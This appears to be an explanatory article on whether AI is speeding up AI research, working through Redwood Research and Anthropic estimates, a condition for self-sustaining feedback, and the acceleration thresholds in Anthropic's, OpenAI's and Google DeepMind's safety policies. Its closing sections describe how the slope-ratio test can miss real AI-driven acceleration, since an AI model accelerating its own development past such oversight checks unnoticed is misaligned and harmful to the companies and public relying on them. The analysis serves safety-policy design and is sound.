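$$\text{speed of progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{\beta} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $L$ is how many times faster the staff work, and $\beta$ measures how much research depends on labour instead of compute. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Redwood's best guess for $\beta$ is 0.55, and it considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table also includes 0.25, the value that comes closest to Anthropic's estimate.

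| Value of β | Speed of progress if staff are 1.55× as fast | Speed of progress if staff are 4× as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.2× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Anthropic's conclusion holds if Redwood's guess of 1.55× is right, since progress then speeds up by at most 1.2×. If the staff were four times as fast, progress would be close to the threshold at Redwood's best guess for $\beta$ and past it at 0.7. Anthropic's claim that staff would need to be about 40× as fast to double the rate of progress assumes labour matters less than Redwood considers plausible. Redwood adds that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8×. Outsiders can check this arithmetic, but not the survey or Anthropic's estimate of how progress depends on labour.

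There are good reasons to doubt the 4× figure. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. In a later METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

The formula can also test whether AI assistance caused the bend. That assistance would have come from the models before Mythos Preview. Todd reports that in February Anthropic's researchers put their average gain from Opus 4.6 at 2.5×. Taken at face value, with $\beta$ at 0.55, that would make progress 1.4 times as fast and add about 6 index points a year to the old trend of 13.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, so Opus 4.6 would have had to help for about a year to produce the difference. It had been out for only two months when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI assistance may have contributed to the bend,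 but it is unlikely to have caused most of it.

By July, Anthropic was also using internal measures that combine productivity estimates with data on how much staff use AI. It publishes little of this, for competitive reasons. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 5 that AI gave a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering work and less in research judgment, but not a sustained doubling of progress. Output can grow much more than the rate of progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but the company does not claim that its rate of progress rose nearly that much.

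### When AI research feeds on itself

Even if AI speeds up research, the gains may not keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would continue to accelerate even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. In their basic model, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute. The more capable model then helps researchers find still better algorithms. They write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

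$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_A$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The second term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the proportion by which research effort rises when AI gains one index point. The third, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take this to be 6.5, the same as for training compute.

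They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. The condition then requires each index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, because 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

Tripling algorithmic efficiency in one year adds about 7 index points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, those points would triple research effort, the increase needed to triple efficiency again the next year. At 9% per point, research effort would not quite double, so progress would slow unless the company kept adding people and chips.

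The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ. The table keeps the other values the same and uses four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per index point needed | Product of the three terms at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3× | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5× | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.2 |

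The condition is already met under the highest estimate, but that estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while some of the others cover only pretraining. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the condition is harder to meet.

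Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so in the near future, because the gain per point has been rising.

The speed of AI progress can double without progress becoming self-sustaining. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates and the product of the three terms stays at 0.6, each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on. The gains add up to 2.5 times the original one, so the speed of progress would eventually level off at 2.5 times what it would have been without AI help. A product of 0.5 would be enough to double the speed in the long run. A company could therefore cross a threshold set at a doubling well before it reached a runaway feedback loop.

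AI help could also produce a brief spurt, because it is likely to improve some parts of the work more than others. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% as much compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. A second tenfold improvement in the same step raises overall efficiency by only another 9%. On a capability index, this spurt would look much like the level shift at Mythos Preview. The return to the old rate afterwards is evidence against a growing feedback loop, but AI could still have made a one-off contribution.

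### The companies' thresholds

Three companies have set thresholds for this risk in their safety policies. The table uses the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| Company and policy | Required speed | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | 2× | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research | Two years' progress in one year |
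| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | 5× | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated |

All three thresholds require AI to be a cause of the faster progress. Anthropic's is in some ways the easiest to meet, because it requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Google DeepMind's applies once a company has already used a model to speed up AI development.

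Under Anthropic's policy, a model also crosses the threshold, regardless of the rate of progress, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic defines competitive as within a factor of five.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, a combined ninefold increase. Twice that rate would mean two ninefold increases in one year, or an 81-fold increase. At 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold increase, the normal year adds about 14 points and the doubled one about 29. The 14-point gain almost exactly matches the current trend for reasoning models on the public index.

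OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, but made in four weeks, which implies that such a step normally takes about 20 weeks. That step was 4.4 points on the public index, so repeating it every four weeks would add about 57 points a year. This roughly indicates the speed OpenAI has in mind, but the company does not define how large a "generational" improvement has to be.

According to Anterola and colleagues, versions of Anthropic's policy up to 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, while the newer version compares it with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new baseline fits the danger better, but it is hypothetical, so it can't be measured directly and outsiders would have to trust the company's estimate.

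### Doubling for a year or five times for three months

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds look very different, but Anterola and colleagues show that they can require the same amount of extra progress. The calculation multiplies the extra speed by the time it lasts:

$$\text{extra progress} = (\text{speed}-1)\times\text{duration}$$

Progress at twice the normal speed for 12 months gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of normal progress. Progress at five times the normal speed for three months gives the same gain, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. The same result holds if capability grows exponentially.

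Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are equivalent if "several months" means three and both companies use the same baseline rate. If it meant six, OpenAI's threshold would require 24 extra months of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The baseline matters because the public index rose 8.3 points a year before the break in April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. If Anthropic used the slower rate and OpenAI the faster one, Anthropic's threshold would require 8.3 extra points and OpenAI's 15.5.

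Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all three companies, which a model would cross by speeding up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. They chose OpenAI's version because a model must be more capable to cross it than to cross the other two, so a company that accepts any of the three thresholds should accept this one too. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to be compatible. Companies could still set stricter limits for themselves.

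The table compares the common threshold with some other possible cases.

| Speed and duration | Extra months of normal progress | Crosses the common threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2× for 12 months | 12 | No |
| 5× for 3 months | 12 | Yes |
| 4× for 12 months | 36 | No |

In the last case, a company makes four years of progress in one year without crossing the common threshold. A measure of accumulated extra progress would detect this, and it would follow directly from the argument that the two companies' thresholds are equivalent.

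The common threshold is also very high. With the fixed baseline of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues use for Claude models, reaching it requires a gain of about 20 points in three months. On the public index, the industry took more than a year to gain 20 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

A real crossing of such a high bar would be hard to miss. Three months at double Anthropic's old rate would add only 3.4 points beyond the old trend, and the published error bars on its recent scores extend about 4 points in each direction. Three months at five times the old rate would add 13.6 points. A threshold set at a doubling is much more useful as an early warning, but it would take many more months of index scores to confirm a crossing.

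### What a ratio can rule out

Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out an AI-driven acceleration, arguing that AI cannot have sped up progress if progress has not sped up at all. If progress has sped up, the company has to investigate the cause.

The argument works only if everything else that drives progress has kept growing as fast as before. The table shows three companies whose old rate was 14 points a year.

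| Situation | Rate without AI research | Added by AI research | Total | Compared with the old rate | Compared with the rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger training runs | 35 | 0 | 35 | 2.5× | 1× |
| AI research on top of steady growth | 14 | 14 | 28 | 2× | 2× |
| AI research while compute growth slows | 7 | 7 | 14 | 1× | 2× |

The company with much larger training runs has the highest slope ratio, although AI did none of its research. The company whose compute growth has slowed has a ratio of 1, even though research done by AI has doubled its progress, and such a doubling is the criterion in Anthropic's current policy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may limit compute growth, so this second case could become realistic.

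A ratio near 1 is also weak evidence against acceleration when there are few models. In the earlier example with quarterly releases, a test with two models after the change missed a real doubling of the rate about three times out of four. Even an accurate ratio could miss progress confined to AI research, because a broad index would show little of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a case, in which models rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms while their other abilities improve at the usual pace.

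The delay also makes the ratio less useful for decisions. A new model's ratio reflects the help that earlier models gave, so by the time the ratio rises, the company is already using a stronger model in its research. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want a minimum that every company could agree to, but for its own early warning a company would need measures that respond sooner, such as careful staff surveys.

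Researchers also disagree about whether a safety threshold should depend on the cause of faster progress. Anthropic objects that more staff or chips would trigger a threshold based on overall speed, as would a feedback loop. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to prepare for other dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both points are right, which is a reason to have two triggers. A company could be required to test its models more often and strengthen its defences when the overall rate is fast, and to control its internal use of AI more strictly when there is evidence that AI is driving the research.

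The second trigger needs data that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Redwood Research wants a third party to survey staff with a precisely defined question. If a company considers the answers too sensitive to publish, it could show them to an external auditor, who could confirm or reject the company's explanation for a high ratio.
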